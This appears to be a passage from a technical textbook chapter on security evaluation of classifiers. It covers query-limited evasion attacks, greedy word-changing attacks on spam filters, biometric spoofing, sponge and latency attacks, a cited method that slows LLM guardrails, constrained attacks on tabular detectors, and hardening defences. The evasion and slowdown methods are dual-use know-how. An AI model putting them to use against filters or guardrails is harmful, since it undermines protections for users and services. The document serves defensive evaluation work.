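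Their analysis also helps to explain why so few probes can be enough. With its unknown constant set to 1, their formula gives about 15 trillion random guesses for an even chance of getting even weakly close to the best direction for a CIFAR-10 picture. That is a loose upper limit, but even millions of guesses would be far too few. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attacker doesn't need to get that close, because getting the right sign for the 20 to 30 per cent of pixels that matter most is enough for success rates above 70 per cent.

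An attack needs more probes if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a first direction ever reaches the chosen label. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, directions taken from random pictures reached it 0.5 per cent of the time, and directions taken from pictures with the desired label reached it 10.1 per cent of the time. If the tries are independent, the attacker needs about 190 on average with random pictures and about 10 with pictures that have the desired label. The paper also compares attacks at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 probes, and its own attack has the highest success rate at all four. The evaluator of a two-label filter can use the figures for the easier task, where any wrong label will do.

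None of these counts applies directly to spam or malware, because they come from attacks on pictures, where the attacker may change every pixel a little. A spammer's changes are all or nothing. Even for pictures, the experiments often allow probes that nobody could send to a real service. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a real service takes pictures with 256 whole-number levels per colour, so a binary search can't measure a change smaller than 1/255 of the full range, and attacks that rely on finer measurements get stuck.

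### When rejected probes cost more

A total count treats every probe alike. Many security systems don't. A site that screens uploads for pornography will accept thousands of holiday pictures without complaint, but may suspend an account after a few rejected ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of probes, Q_flagged the number that the classifier rejects, c₀ the price of any probe, and c_flagged the extra price of a rejection. In their experiments, at least half of the probes in every existing attack were rejections.

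Even binary search looks different under this measure, because about half of its probes land on the rejected side. The attacker can instead start at the accepted input and move towards the rejected one in steps of a thousandth. That takes many more probes, but only the last one is rejected. The researchers compare this to a classic puzzle, in which you must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. With two eggs, you can take large steps until the first breaks, then go back one large step and continue in small ones.

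The next table shows the average cost of locating the boundary to within a thousandth, assuming it is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two inputs. An ordinary probe costs one unit.

| Search | Probes | Rejections | Cost if rejections cost nothing extra | Cost if a rejection costs 10 extra | Cost if a rejection costs 1,000 extra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 5,010 |
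| Large steps, then small | 32 | 2 | 32 | 52 | 2,032 |
| Small steps only | 500 | 1 | 500 | 510 | 1,500 |

Each method has the lowest figure in one of the three columns that measure the attacker's effort. An evaluator who simulates only binary search would overestimate the effort needed by an attacker who approaches the boundary in small steps.

The creeping search helps only with measuring distances. In HopSkipJump, over 90 per cent of the probes test random steps around a boundary point, and about half of those will be rejected however the attacker arranges them. OPT, an older attack, measures a full distance along every random direction, so it uses the most probes in total of any attack in the earlier table. With the creeping search, OPT needed 686 rejections to reach the same size of change, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump. But it also needed about 350 times as many accepted probes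 as the original OPT, so the search is worthwhile only if accepted probes hardly matter to the attacker.

The changes to RayS gave a better trade-off. On the three tasks where the researchers ran the classifier themselves, the modified attack needed 103 to 181 rejections, a little under half as many as the original, but used two to three times as many probes. A compromise that combined large and small steps with stopping early reduced both counts.

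They also attacked a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 pictures. To bring the median change down to 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable, the original RayS took 225 probes, of which 172 were rejections. The modified version took 311, of which 79 were rejections. The original needs fewer probes in total, but under the cost formula the modified version is better once a rejection counts as about two ordinary probes.

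Debenedetti and colleagues used published moderation rules to estimate roughly how much worse a rejection is for an attacker than an ordinary probe. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations and let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. From rules like these, they guess that a rejection is 1,000 to 10,000 times worse. If the attacker drops each account at its seventh violation, the modified attack uses up 12 accounts and the original uses up 25. The service they attacked charges the same for every query, so these account totals are calculated for a site that might use such a detector.

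The ratio can also be close to zero. A spammer who mails test messages to their own account may suffer no consequences even if half of them land in the spam folder, but for an intruder inside a company network, one rejected connection may prompt an investigation. The evaluator has to find out what the system does after a rejection before deciding how much weight to give it.

### Choosing a budget for an evaluation

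The probe budget should be based on the attacker's means, not on the number of probes a published attack used. An evaluator can work out how many accounts the attacker can get, how many probes and rejections each will survive, how fast the answers arrive, and how long the attack stays worthwhile. If the attacker has 20 accounts that each survive seven rejections and 1,000 probes, the limits are 140 rejections and 20,000 probes in total. In the test on the commercial detector, the modified RayS stays within both limits, while the original sends fewer probes but exceeds the rejection limit.

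Slow answers delay some attacks more than others. In a binary search, the attacker needs each answer before choosing the next midpoint, but can search along 100 features at the same time. So if each answer takes a day, the 1,000 probes from the start of this section take only ten days.

Running the simulated attack well past the chosen probe budget reveals more than a single pass or fail at that budget. For each malicious input, the evaluator can record the total and rejected probes needed to first evade within the allowed change. Debenedetti and colleagues also recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can weight them as they see fit. The evaluator can then plot the share of inputs that evade against the budget. A median alone would mislead, because half of the inputs may evade with fewer probes, and an attacker who can send one successful message a million times needs only the input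 that takes the fewest.

The plot should also include inputs that never evade, counted as failures at every budget tried. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, counting the excluded runs this way would move the overall median to about the 60th percentile of successful runs for naive Bayes and about the 69th for maximum entropy. The probe count should also include the probes the attacker uses to find the starting inputs and tune the attack against the target.

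One of the budgets should be zero, because an attacker with a good substitute model may not need to probe. A defender also shouldn't rely on an attack needing slightly more probes than the system allows, because another attack may need far fewer. On the same ImageNet classifier and with the same limit on each pixel, HopSkipJump took 3,591 probes and RayS took 328. A system that cut attackers off at 1,000 probes would have looked safe in an evaluation that used only HopSkipJump.

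## Measuring the errors caused in the classification phase

After simulating an attack, the evaluator has altered inputs but doesn't know how often the classifier will fail in use. That depends on how well the classifier handles the altered inputs, what share of the traffic they make up, and which errors hurt the people who rely on it.

### Why cross-validation can't answer this

Cross-validation can't measure the errors that spammers would cause by adapting to the filter. All the collected emails were written before the filter existed, so no spammer could have studied it and rewritten their spam to evade it. Some of the spam may be disguised, but its senders were trying to get past other filters. Collecting more emails of the same kind would only make the estimate for ordinary spam more precise.

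Biggio and colleagues therefore test the filter on their mixture of altered and unaltered inputs.

Suppose the filter catches 98 per cent of ordinary spam but only 10 per cent of altered spam, and spammers alter 30 per cent of what they send. The filter then catches

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.716,

or 71.6 per cent. Out of 1,000 spam emails, it misses 284 instead of 20, so users see about fourteen times as much spam. If a is the altered share, the detection rate is 0.98 − 0.88a. Nobody knows a in advance, so it helps to report the rates for ordinary and altered spam separately and let readers try their own value.

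To build the test set, the evaluator repeats three steps until it is large enough:

1. Pick a class, legitimate or spam, according to the share of each expected in use.
2. Decide at random whether the attacker has altered this input, using the altered share for that class. For legitimate mail the share is usually zero.
3. Draw an input from the matching pile, then put it back.

Biggio and colleagues expect the resulting estimates to have statistical properties similar to those of ordinary estimates, since the procedure uses the same kind of resampling. But because inputs are drawn with replacement, a small pool can fill a large test set. For example, 10,000 draws from 50 altered emails still provide evidence about only those 50 emails.

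### The best attack on a linear filter

The set of altered inputs should contain the most damaging ones the attacker could make. For a linear filter on yes-or-no features, the evaluator can find these exactly, assuming the attacker knows every weight and may change at most n_max words, either by adding a word or by misspelling one so that the filter no longer recognises it.

Adding word i changes the score by wᵢ, and misspelling it changes the score by −wᵢ. Let Δᵢ be whichever of these applies to the email at hand. If the attacker changes the words in a set S, the new score is

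g(x′) = g(x) + Σ Δᵢ, summed over the words i in S.

The effect of each change doesn't depend on the others, so the attacker gets the lowest score by making the n_max changes with the most negative Δᵢ, or all those with negative Δᵢ if there are fewer than n_max. If the attacker left out a change with a more negative Δᵢ than one they made, swapping the two would lower the score without using more changes.

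The attacker goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first. They add each missing word with a negative weight, misspell each present word with a positive weight, and skip the rest. This greedy algorithm takes the best remaining step each time. The best eleven changes are the best ten plus one more, so a single pass finds the lowest possible score for any number of allowed changes.

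Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, assume an attacker who makes the score as low as the constraints allow. If the attacker stopped as soon as the score fell below zero, the defender could catch emails that barely pass by making the threshold slightly stricter, with some extra false positives. Assuming the lowest possible score also lets the evaluator test the same altered emails at any threshold.

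The greedy algorithm can fail when some changes use up more of the attacker's limit than others. Suppose the limit is 4 units. One change uses 3 units and lowers the score by 5, and two others use 2 units each and lower it by 3 each. The algorithm picks the first change because it lowers the score most per unit, but that leaves too little for another change. The other two together would have lowered the score by 6. The algorithm can also fail when features are linked, because one change then alters the effect of another. For classifiers with curved boundaries, Biggio, Corona and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It can get stuck before reaching the lowest score, which makes the classifier look safer than it is.

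### Eight spam filters under attack

Biggio and colleagues tried the greedy attack on filters trained on TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in order of arrival and tested on the next 10,000. Testing on later mail is closer to real use than a random split because it includes some ordinary drift.

They compared two ways of learning the weights of a linear filter: a support vector machine and logistic regression, which fits the weights to predict the probability that an email is spam. They trained each method four times, using the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words that best separated spam from legitimate mail in the training set, which made eight filters. The simulated attacker altered every spam email in the test set but no legitimate ones.

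The researchers measured performance by the area under part of the ROC curve. A ROC curve plots the share of spam caught (TP) against the share of legitimate mail blocked (FP) as the threshold moves. They used only the part where the filter blocks at most 10 per cent of legitimate mail:

AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1.

A perfect filter scores 0.1.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so an ordinary test gave the designer no strong reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every budget, and Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose it.

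All eight reached zero once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. Even a threshold that blocked a tenth of legitimate mail would then catch none of the altered spam. The best filter therefore forces the spammer to change more words but doesn't stop one who can change 50. Lowd and Meek's attacker changed fewer words, a median of 10 to 34, but had to get only one email past the filter, while getting every test email past it took 30 to 50.

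Biggio and colleagues don't explain why the winning filter held up better. The filter may spread its weight over more words, so each change lowers the score less. The ranking also comes from one collection and one split, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the data.

The simulated attacker could misspell or insert any word, even if that made the offer unreadable. The simulation also changed feature vectors instead of emails, so it would not account for any common misspelling that is itself one of the 20,000 words and has a weight.

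### One fake fingerprint

Biggio and colleagues also tested a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face. Each matcher scores how closely the visitor resembles the person they claim to be. The researchers simulated an impostor who fakes only one trait, although many people had assumed that an impostor would have to fake both.

The system combines the two scores by a likelihood ratio. It accepts the visitor if

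p(scores | genuine) ÷ p(scores | impostor) ≥ t.

Biggio and colleagues treat the two scores as independent within each class, so the combined ratio is the fingerprint's ratio multiplied by the face's. As a made-up example, suppose a copied fingerprint gets a score 10,000 times as likely for a genuine user as for an impostor, while the impostor's own face gets a score 20 times as likely for an impostor as for a genuine user. The combined ratio is 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500, so the impostor passes any threshold up to 500 despite having the wrong face.

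The experiment used scores from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for 517 people, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. It simulated a perfect fake by replacing one of the impostor's scores with a genuine user's, which avoided having to make fake fingers.

At the threshold where the system accepts 90 per cent of genuine users, it accepted 0.1 per cent of impostors in the ordinary test. It accepted about 10 per cent of impostors when they used a fake face and about 70 per cent when they used a fake fingerprint. The acceptance rate for genuine users stayed at 90 per cent because the attack doesn't alter their samples.

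Fakes are imperfect in practice, and the researchers concede that their assumption may be too pessimistic. The 70 per cent figure is therefore better as evidence that an impostor need not fake both traits than as a forecast of how often impostors will get in.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve plots performance against the strength of the simulated attack. In the spam experiment, strength is the number of words the attacker may change. The table gives points from two invented curves. Both show the share of altered spam that the filter catches when its threshold is set to block 1 per cent of legitimate mail.

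| Words the attacker may change | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 98% | 70% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Filter B | 96% | 93% | 85% | 55% | 10% |

The first column shows the ordinary test, where filter A does better. Filter B overtakes it before five words are changed and stays ahead from then on. To choose between them, the designer needs to know how many words real spammers can change and how much of their spam they will alter. If spammers change ten words in a fraction *a* of their emails, filter A catches 98 − 68*a* per cent of all spam and filter B catches 96 − 11*a* per cent, so filter B is better when *a* exceeds about 3.5 per cent.

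Curves also cross in real experiments. In a poisoning experiment, Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of an intrusion detector, measuring attack strength by the share of malicious packets in the training data. The setting that did slightly better without an attack fell behind when that share was only about 1 per cent, while the other hardly changed until the share passed 30 per cent.

A plot of detection rate against the attacker's budget can also reveal a faulty simulation. An attacker allowed to change up to twenty words can choose to change only ten, so a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker. If the measured detection rate rises with the budget by more than chance would explain, the attack program has missed attacks that it found with a smaller budget.

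A useful evaluation draws one curve for an attacker who knows everything and another for one with realistic knowledge. Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe the first curve as a lower bound on performance under attack. The bound holds only for the changes that the simulation allows, and only if the program finds the best attack. The gap between the curves measures how much the defender gains from the attacker's ignorance. A defender who relies on that gap depends on secrets that may leak or that the attacker may discover by probing.

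### Choosing the metric

Overall accuracy is a poor measure because it depends on the mix of classes and can hide an attack. Suppose the test set has 9,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, and the filter blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. In the earlier example, where spammers alter 30 per cent of their mail, accuracy falls only from 98.9 to 96.3 per cent, although fourteen times as much spam gets through.

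The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is easier to interpret. In an evasion attack, the legitimate mail stays the same, so fixing the false-positive rate also fixes the threshold. The evaluator can set the threshold before the attack, as a real designer would have to.

An area such as AUC₁₀% averages over many thresholds, so two filters with the same area can perform differently at the threshold a company needs. Suppose one filter catches 90 per cent of spam at every threshold. Another catches no spam at thresholds where it blocks less than 1 per cent of legitimate mail, and all spam at the rest. Both have an AUC₁₀% of 0.09, but a company that can tolerate losing at most 0.5 per cent of its legitimate mail could use only the first.

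Testing very strict thresholds requires a lot of legitimate mail. About a third of the TREC collection is legitimate. If the same is true of the 10,000 test emails, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about three emails, and one more mistake would raise the estimate by a third.

The metric also has to match the attacker's goal. For an indiscriminate attack, the average share of malicious inputs that pass is a natural measure. It may not suit a spammer who needs only one of several campaigns to get through. If each of 20 campaigns independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 per cent. Similar campaigns tend to pass or fail together, so simulating the whole set is better than assuming independence.

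For a targeted attack, an average over targets can mislead. In the biometric experiment, the researchers chose each impostor's victim at random, so an acceptance rate of 10 per cent could mean that every client faces the same modest risk, or that a tenth of the clients are easy to impersonate and the others are safe. The evaluator should report the rate for each client, or at least for the most exposed clients.

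Averaging over attack methods causes a similar problem. If one attack gets 30 per cent of inputs through and another gets 25 per cent through, an attacker who can choose the right one for each input gets between 30 and 55 per cent through, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To find the worst case, the evaluator counts an input as a successful evasion if either attack works on it, as Mamede and colleagues did for deepfakes.

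### Blocking and delaying legitimate users

All these measures count malicious inputs that get through. An availability attack harms legitimate users instead, and may succeed without causing any false negatives. Barreno and colleagues found such attacks on learning components uncommon when the attacker has no control over training. Four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues still described them as "not currently considered to be of interest".

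Each example that Barreno and colleagues gave needs a different measurement. When an attacker forges the origin of intrusions to get an innocent machine blocked, the classifier labels every intrusion correctly, and its error rates on individual inputs may not change. The harm comes from the rule that blocks the apparent sender, so an evaluator has to run the classifier together with that rule and count the legitimate connections that the system then refuses.

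When replies to a forged spam campaign bury the victim's real mail, the useful measure is how long the victim takes to find a legitimate message. Barreno and colleagues point out that each victim requires a large campaign, which limits how many victims a spammer can target. Some filters also block bounce messages, so the spammer may have to send even more spam.

If a filter is slow to analyse pictures, the evaluator can calculate how many picture emails would overload it. Suppose the filter needs 10 milliseconds for a text email and one second for an email with a picture, and 50 text emails arrive every second. The text emails take up half of the filter's time. One picture email every two seconds would take up the other half, and any more would make the queue keep growing. An attacker could therefore delay everyone's mail with about 1,800 picture emails an hour, even if the filter labels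 all of them correctly.

### Inputs that slow a neural network

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) exploited two causes of variation in a neural network's time and energy use to look for inputs of ordinary size that make it use far more of either than usual.

A language model splits its text into pieces called tokens, and each extra token adds work. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 characters and becomes 4 tokens. A single typing error raises this to 7, and a string of 16 letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens.

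The number of zeros inside the network can also affect how much energy it uses. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces few zeros removes the saving.

An attacker who can only send queries can still search for inputs that slow the model down. Shumailov and colleagues started with random inputs, measured the time or energy each one took, and used a genetic algorithm to produce inputs that took more. Time and energy often rose about 30-fold on language models. They also used a 50-character input to raise the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Their attacker faced no limit on the number of queries.

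These results don't carry over directly to a spam filter. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), *Sponge Examples* attributes most of the slowdown in language models to the number of tokens they read and write. An attacker can make a translation model write more because it keeps writing until it produces an end marker, whereas an ordinary classifier returns one label.

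The effect on image classifiers was weaker from the start. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study couldn't reproduce the original results and measured at most about 3 per cent more energy use. Ordinary software for graphics processors generally doesn't skip zeros, so reducing their number may not increase energy use. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) studied how attack images reduce the number of zeros and found simpler attacks that had a similar effect in a fraction of the computing time.

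Spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses and suit low-power devices, are more exposed. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tested attacks tailored to each input and a single change applied to every input. Gu and colleagues report that the tailored attacks raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while leaving at least 98 per cent of the predictions unchanged. The single change raised it by at most a factor of 1.24. Tailoring took about four minutes per input on one set of gesture recordings, which is too slow for live data.

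Attackers can also target the workload of classifiers that use more computation on harder inputs. One common design puts a small classifier on a phone or camera and sends uncertain inputs to a larger one in the cloud. *GateDrain*, a 2026 attack that Gu and colleagues review, made slight changes to pictures that lowered the small classifier's confidence. The share sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent, which more than doubled the cloud's load without any extra requests.

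That cloud service was already near capacity, so the effect on other users was larger. In one simulation, the 99th-percentile delay of their requests grew more than tenfold. Across four patterns of arriving requests, it grew by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8.

Guardrails, the models that screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot, are another case. They do a classifier's job, but some write out lengthy reasoning before deciding, which gives them the same weakness as the translator. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that traps a guardrail in long chains of reasoning and slows it by a factor of up to 148.

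### Reporting a slowdown

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

cost of the attack input ÷ median cost of comparable harmless inputs,

where the cost can be time, energy or a count of operations. The harmless inputs should match the attack in outward size and run on the same model and hardware. If the attacker started from a particular input, that input's own cost goes in the denominator. A large factor may just reflect a tiny denominator, so the evaluator should also give the absolute numbers. For the Azure translator, the six seconds tell a reader more than the factor of 6,000.

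A slow stage may matter little to the whole system. If a stage normally takes a share s of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor k, the total time grows by a factor of

1 − s + sk.

If a stage takes 5 per cent of a system's running time, making that stage 100 times slower makes the whole system about 6 times slower. Gu and colleagues report measurements from self-driving car software, where an attack made object tracking 454 times slower on average but the whole camera system 28 times slower.

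The factor also depends on the settings of the system under attack. Gu and colleagues describe an independent test of four attacks that flood an object detector with false candidates, which it then has to compare and sort out. The attacks didn't transfer between versions or sizes of the detector, and the possible delay depended partly on the detector's limit on candidates, which the original papers hadn't stated.

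The same test lowered the limit on how many objects the detector reports from 300 to 10, which cut the number reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But the detector applies this limit after comparing the candidates, so the smaller output doesn't show that it did less work. To limit the work, the designer has to cap what enters the step that takes the most computation. A mail filter, for example, could cap the size of the pictures it analyses.

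For a shared service, the evaluator should measure how the attack affects other people's requests. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile delays, and how many useful requests the service completes.

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to stop processing any input that exceeds a limit on time or energy. The system then returns an error, and the evaluator has to find out what happens to the input. If a mail filter delivers emails that it had no time to classify, a spammer can evade it by sending emails that are slow to analyse. If it holds them back, legitimate emails with large pictures may never arrive. The test should therefore count spam delivered after a time-out as a false negative and legitimate mail held back after one as a false positive.

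## Using limits on change as a defence

Evaluators need data-manipulation constraints to keep simulated attacks realistic, but defenders may hope that the constraints also protect the classifier. If most of the inputs that would fool a classifier can't exist, the classifier is safer than an unrestricted attack suggests. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) calls it reasonable to expect standard attack methods to work less well on network traffic for this reason. Later experiments support this for attacks that ignore the constraints, but much less for attacks designed with them in mind.

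### Rules learned from data

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured the protection on NSL-KDD, a collection of network connections, and on a data set describing 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones. A program derived the rules by listing every possible rule of a simple form, then removing each one that some real record broke.

Suppose the records show the service SSH over the protocol TCP, DNS over both TCP and UDP, and NTP over UDP. The rule "the protocol is UDP or the service is NTP" is discarded because SSH over TCP breaks it. The rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" is kept because no record breaks it, and it forbids SSH over UDP. The researchers chose the setting that forbids the least, which left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for the phishing data.

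They then attacked classifiers with PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard method from image research. PGD repeatedly moves every feature a little in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while staying within a distance limit. After more than ten steps, between 60 and 82 per cent of the altered inputs broke a rule. A second program tried to repair them by changing up to a fifth of the features. It failed on about 40 per cent of the phishing inputs, and many of the inputs it repaired no longer fooled the classifier. Enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by up to 34 per cent.

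Sheatsley and colleagues also wrote an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10 per cent of its inputs broke a rule, and the repair program fixed nearly all of those. So some of the protection came from PGD changing every feature at once, which an attacker can avoid.

A working system that rejected every record that broke a learned rule would also turn away some legitimate traffic merely because it was new. When the researchers learned the rules from the training data alone, 1.7 per cent of the ordinary NSL-KDD test records and 0.45 per cent of the phishing test records broke at least one. The researchers suggest flagging these records for attention, which is a safer use of rules that a program has inferred.

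### An attack that treats the rules as part of the problem

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wrote the rules down instead of learning them. One of their four data sets holds loan applications, where the monthly instalment I has to match the loan L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

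I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ ÷ ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1 per cent a month has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,000 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible, because the instalment should be 298.93. The difference of 33.21 measures how badly the record breaks the rule linking loan and instalment. Every other rule has a similar penalty, which is zero when the record obeys that rule.

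The MoEvA2 attack is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original input, which obeys all the rules, then mixes and mutates them. It keeps the versions that do best at combining a low malicious score from the classifier, a small distance from the original and a low total penalty for breaking rules. The attacker needs the classifier's scores and knows the features and the rules.

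The table compares MoEvA2 with PGD on two neural networks, one that assesses loans and one that detects botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked machines under one controller). Each figure is a share of the original inputs.

| Target | Attack | Found a valid input within the distance limit | Fooled the classifier, rules ignored | Did both with the same input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
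| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnets | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The botnet data had 360 rules linking features and 324 features that the attacker couldn't change, yet the attack succeeded every time. The researchers also tried using a mathematical solver to repair PGD's inputs afterwards. On the botnet data, the solver made every input valid, but the classifier then caught them all. Sheatsley and colleagues saw something similar after their repairs, so their 34 per cent seems to reflect the weakness of repairing inputs late more than a scarcity of valid evasions.

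The rules seemed to matter more for random forests, which classify by the vote of many decision trees. MoEvA2 succeeded against them on 41.5 per cent of loan applications, 39.3 per cent of malware, 31.9 per cent of phishing addresses and 5.4 per cent of botnet connections. But even when the researchers ignored the rules, it evaded the botnet forest only 7.6 per cent of the time, so most of that forest's resistance did not come from the rules.

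Attackers who alter malware face a stricter limit, because the program still has to work. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) reports that this limit didn't prevent evasion. Its attacks inserted harmless content that never runs, at the end of the file or in new sections. They bypassed two popular detectors with few probes, even when the detectors returned only labels.

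### How a weak attack makes a classifier look safe

Researchers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, count an input that breaks a rule as correctly classified. This is reasonable because nobody could send that input, but it gives the classifier a high score when an attack keeps producing impossible inputs.

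The results for one neural network, TabTransformer, show how large the effect can be. When it was not under attack, it caught 93.6 per cent of phishing addresses. All the attacks in the table could change an address's features by the same total distance.

| Attack | Phishing addresses still caught |
| --- | --- |
| LowProFool, an older gradient attack | 93.6% |
| CPGD, which adds the penalties to PGD | 91.9% |
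| CAPGD, an improved CPGD | 10.9% |
| CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MOEVA on whatever is left | 8.9% |

MOEVA is the genetic attack described above under a slightly different name. An evaluator who stopped at CPGD would conclude that the rules had almost eliminated evasion. CAPGD uses the same penalties but halves its step when it stops making progress, recomputes linked features after each step, and makes a second attempt from a random starting point. These changes reduced the detection rate by 81 percentage points with the same classifier and rules.

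On the botnet data, even CAPGD had no effect on any of the five network designs. The genetic search got every botnet connection past TabNet, which had caught 96.1 per cent before the attack. RLN still caught 94.0 per cent after 100 rounds of the search but none after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG caught about 95 per cent throughout. Withstanding this search is better evidence of safety than withstanding CAPGD, because the search had broken similar classifiers.

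When Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the rules at every step of a gradient attack, the valid inputs sometimes formed small, isolated regions around the starting point, and the attack couldn't leave them. This may explain why gradient attacks do poorly here. A genetic algorithm can mix two inputs and reach another valid region without crossing the invalid space between.

Ignoring the rules altogether doesn't give a safe overestimate of the danger either. PGD, which ignored them, fooled the loan classifier 22.2 per cent of the time, while MoEvA2, which obeyed them, succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the two kinds of test across many ordinarily trained networks and found no relation between their results. A designer who picked the network that best resisted unrestricted attacks could therefore choose one that resists rule-abiding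 attacks poorly.

For every failed attack, the evaluator should record whether the classifier caught a valid input or the attack never produced one. If most failures are of the second kind, the attack needs work before anyone can draw conclusions about the classifier. Restricting an attack to valid inputs need not slow it much. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran HopSkipJump on network flows and got values as high as 247,739 for a feature that records the state of a connection as a category. A version limited to valid categories avoided this and took little extra time.

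### Giving less weight to what the attacker can change

The constraints alone leave many evasions open, so a designer may try to build a classifier that makes better use of the constraints. The most direct way is to drop the features that the attacker controls. By Li's classification, this would remove 20 of NSL-KDD's 41 features, and a patient attacker could still influence 9 of the remaining 21.

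The accuracy lost by dropping features that attackers can change depends on how well the remaining features can replace them. Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD to 11 features to make their rule learning faster, and accuracy fell from 77 to 70 per cent. On the phishing data they kept 10 of 48 features and still reached over 94 per cent, matching the maximum found in earlier work. They removed features because they were redundant, not because attackers could change them, so removing features for security could reduce accuracy more.

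A milder option is to reduce the weights of harmless words that anybody can add. The five-word filter has weights of +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −1.2 for "invoice", −1.0 for "meeting" and −0.4 for "regards", with a constant of −0.5. A spammer who must keep "free" can get through by deleting "winner" and adding "invoice" and "meeting". If the designer halves the three negative word weights, the filter still blocks the spam, which scores 0.2 even after the spammer deletes "winner" and adds all three harmless words.

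The same change also harms honest senders. A legitimate email with "free", "invoice" and "meeting" scored −0.7 on the old filter and passed, but it scores 0.4 on the new one and is blocked. The words that help a spammer evade the filter are also evidence that an email is genuine, and the filter can't ignore them in spam while counting them in legitimate email.

A third option is to spread the classifier's weight over many features, so that each change helps the attacker less. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector described earlier, did this but still failed against an attack that added many features at once.

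### Surviving the loss of features

Globerson and Roweis proposed in 2006 to train a classifier on the assumption that some features will be missing when it is in use. For a linear spam filter, the idea is easy to write down. If a spammer can delete or misspell any K words, the lowest score they can reach is

g(x) − (the sum of the K largest positive weights among the words in the email).

The learning algorithm then chooses weights that still classify the training emails correctly at this lower score, instead of at g(x).

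A second filter that gives "free" a weight of 3.3 and "winner" 0.2 scores the spam at 3.0, the same as the five-word filter, so an ordinary test on this email doesn't distinguish them. If the spammer removes "free", the five-word filter scores the email at 1.0 and still blocks it, while the second filter scores it at −0.3 and lets it through. Training against the loss of one word favours the five-word filter because it doesn't rely on a single word.

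The protection ends when the attacker can remove more than K features. For example, removing both words also defeats the first filter. The filter has to work without the best K words in every email, so a larger K makes it rely on weaker evidence. If K is too large, too little evidence remains to separate spam from ordinary mail. Spammers can also add words, which the formula ignores, so a filter trained this way may still give "invoice" a large negative weight.

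### Classifiers that additions can't fool

In a *monotonic* classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the malicious score, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding content. Incer and colleagues proposed such classifiers for malware detection in 2018. A linear filter is monotonic if none of its weights is negative.

If a monotonic classifier blocks an input, it is guaranteed to block every version that only adds to that input, no matter how many additions or probes the attacker makes. The Windows malware attacks above add content that never runs, and the attack on DREBIN copies harmless code into an app without removing anything. A monotonic classifier would stop both, provided that additions can only raise its feature values.

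Many features don't behave this way. Suppose a file of 1,000 bytes contains 100 suspicious ones. If the attacker appends 1,000 harmless bytes, the number of suspicious bytes stays at 100 but their share falls from 10 to 5 per cent. A classifier that is monotonic in the share would then rate the file as less suspicious. The malware data in *TabularBench* has this problem because its features include the proportion of each possible byte value. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to replace proportions and averages with counts or yes-or-no features.

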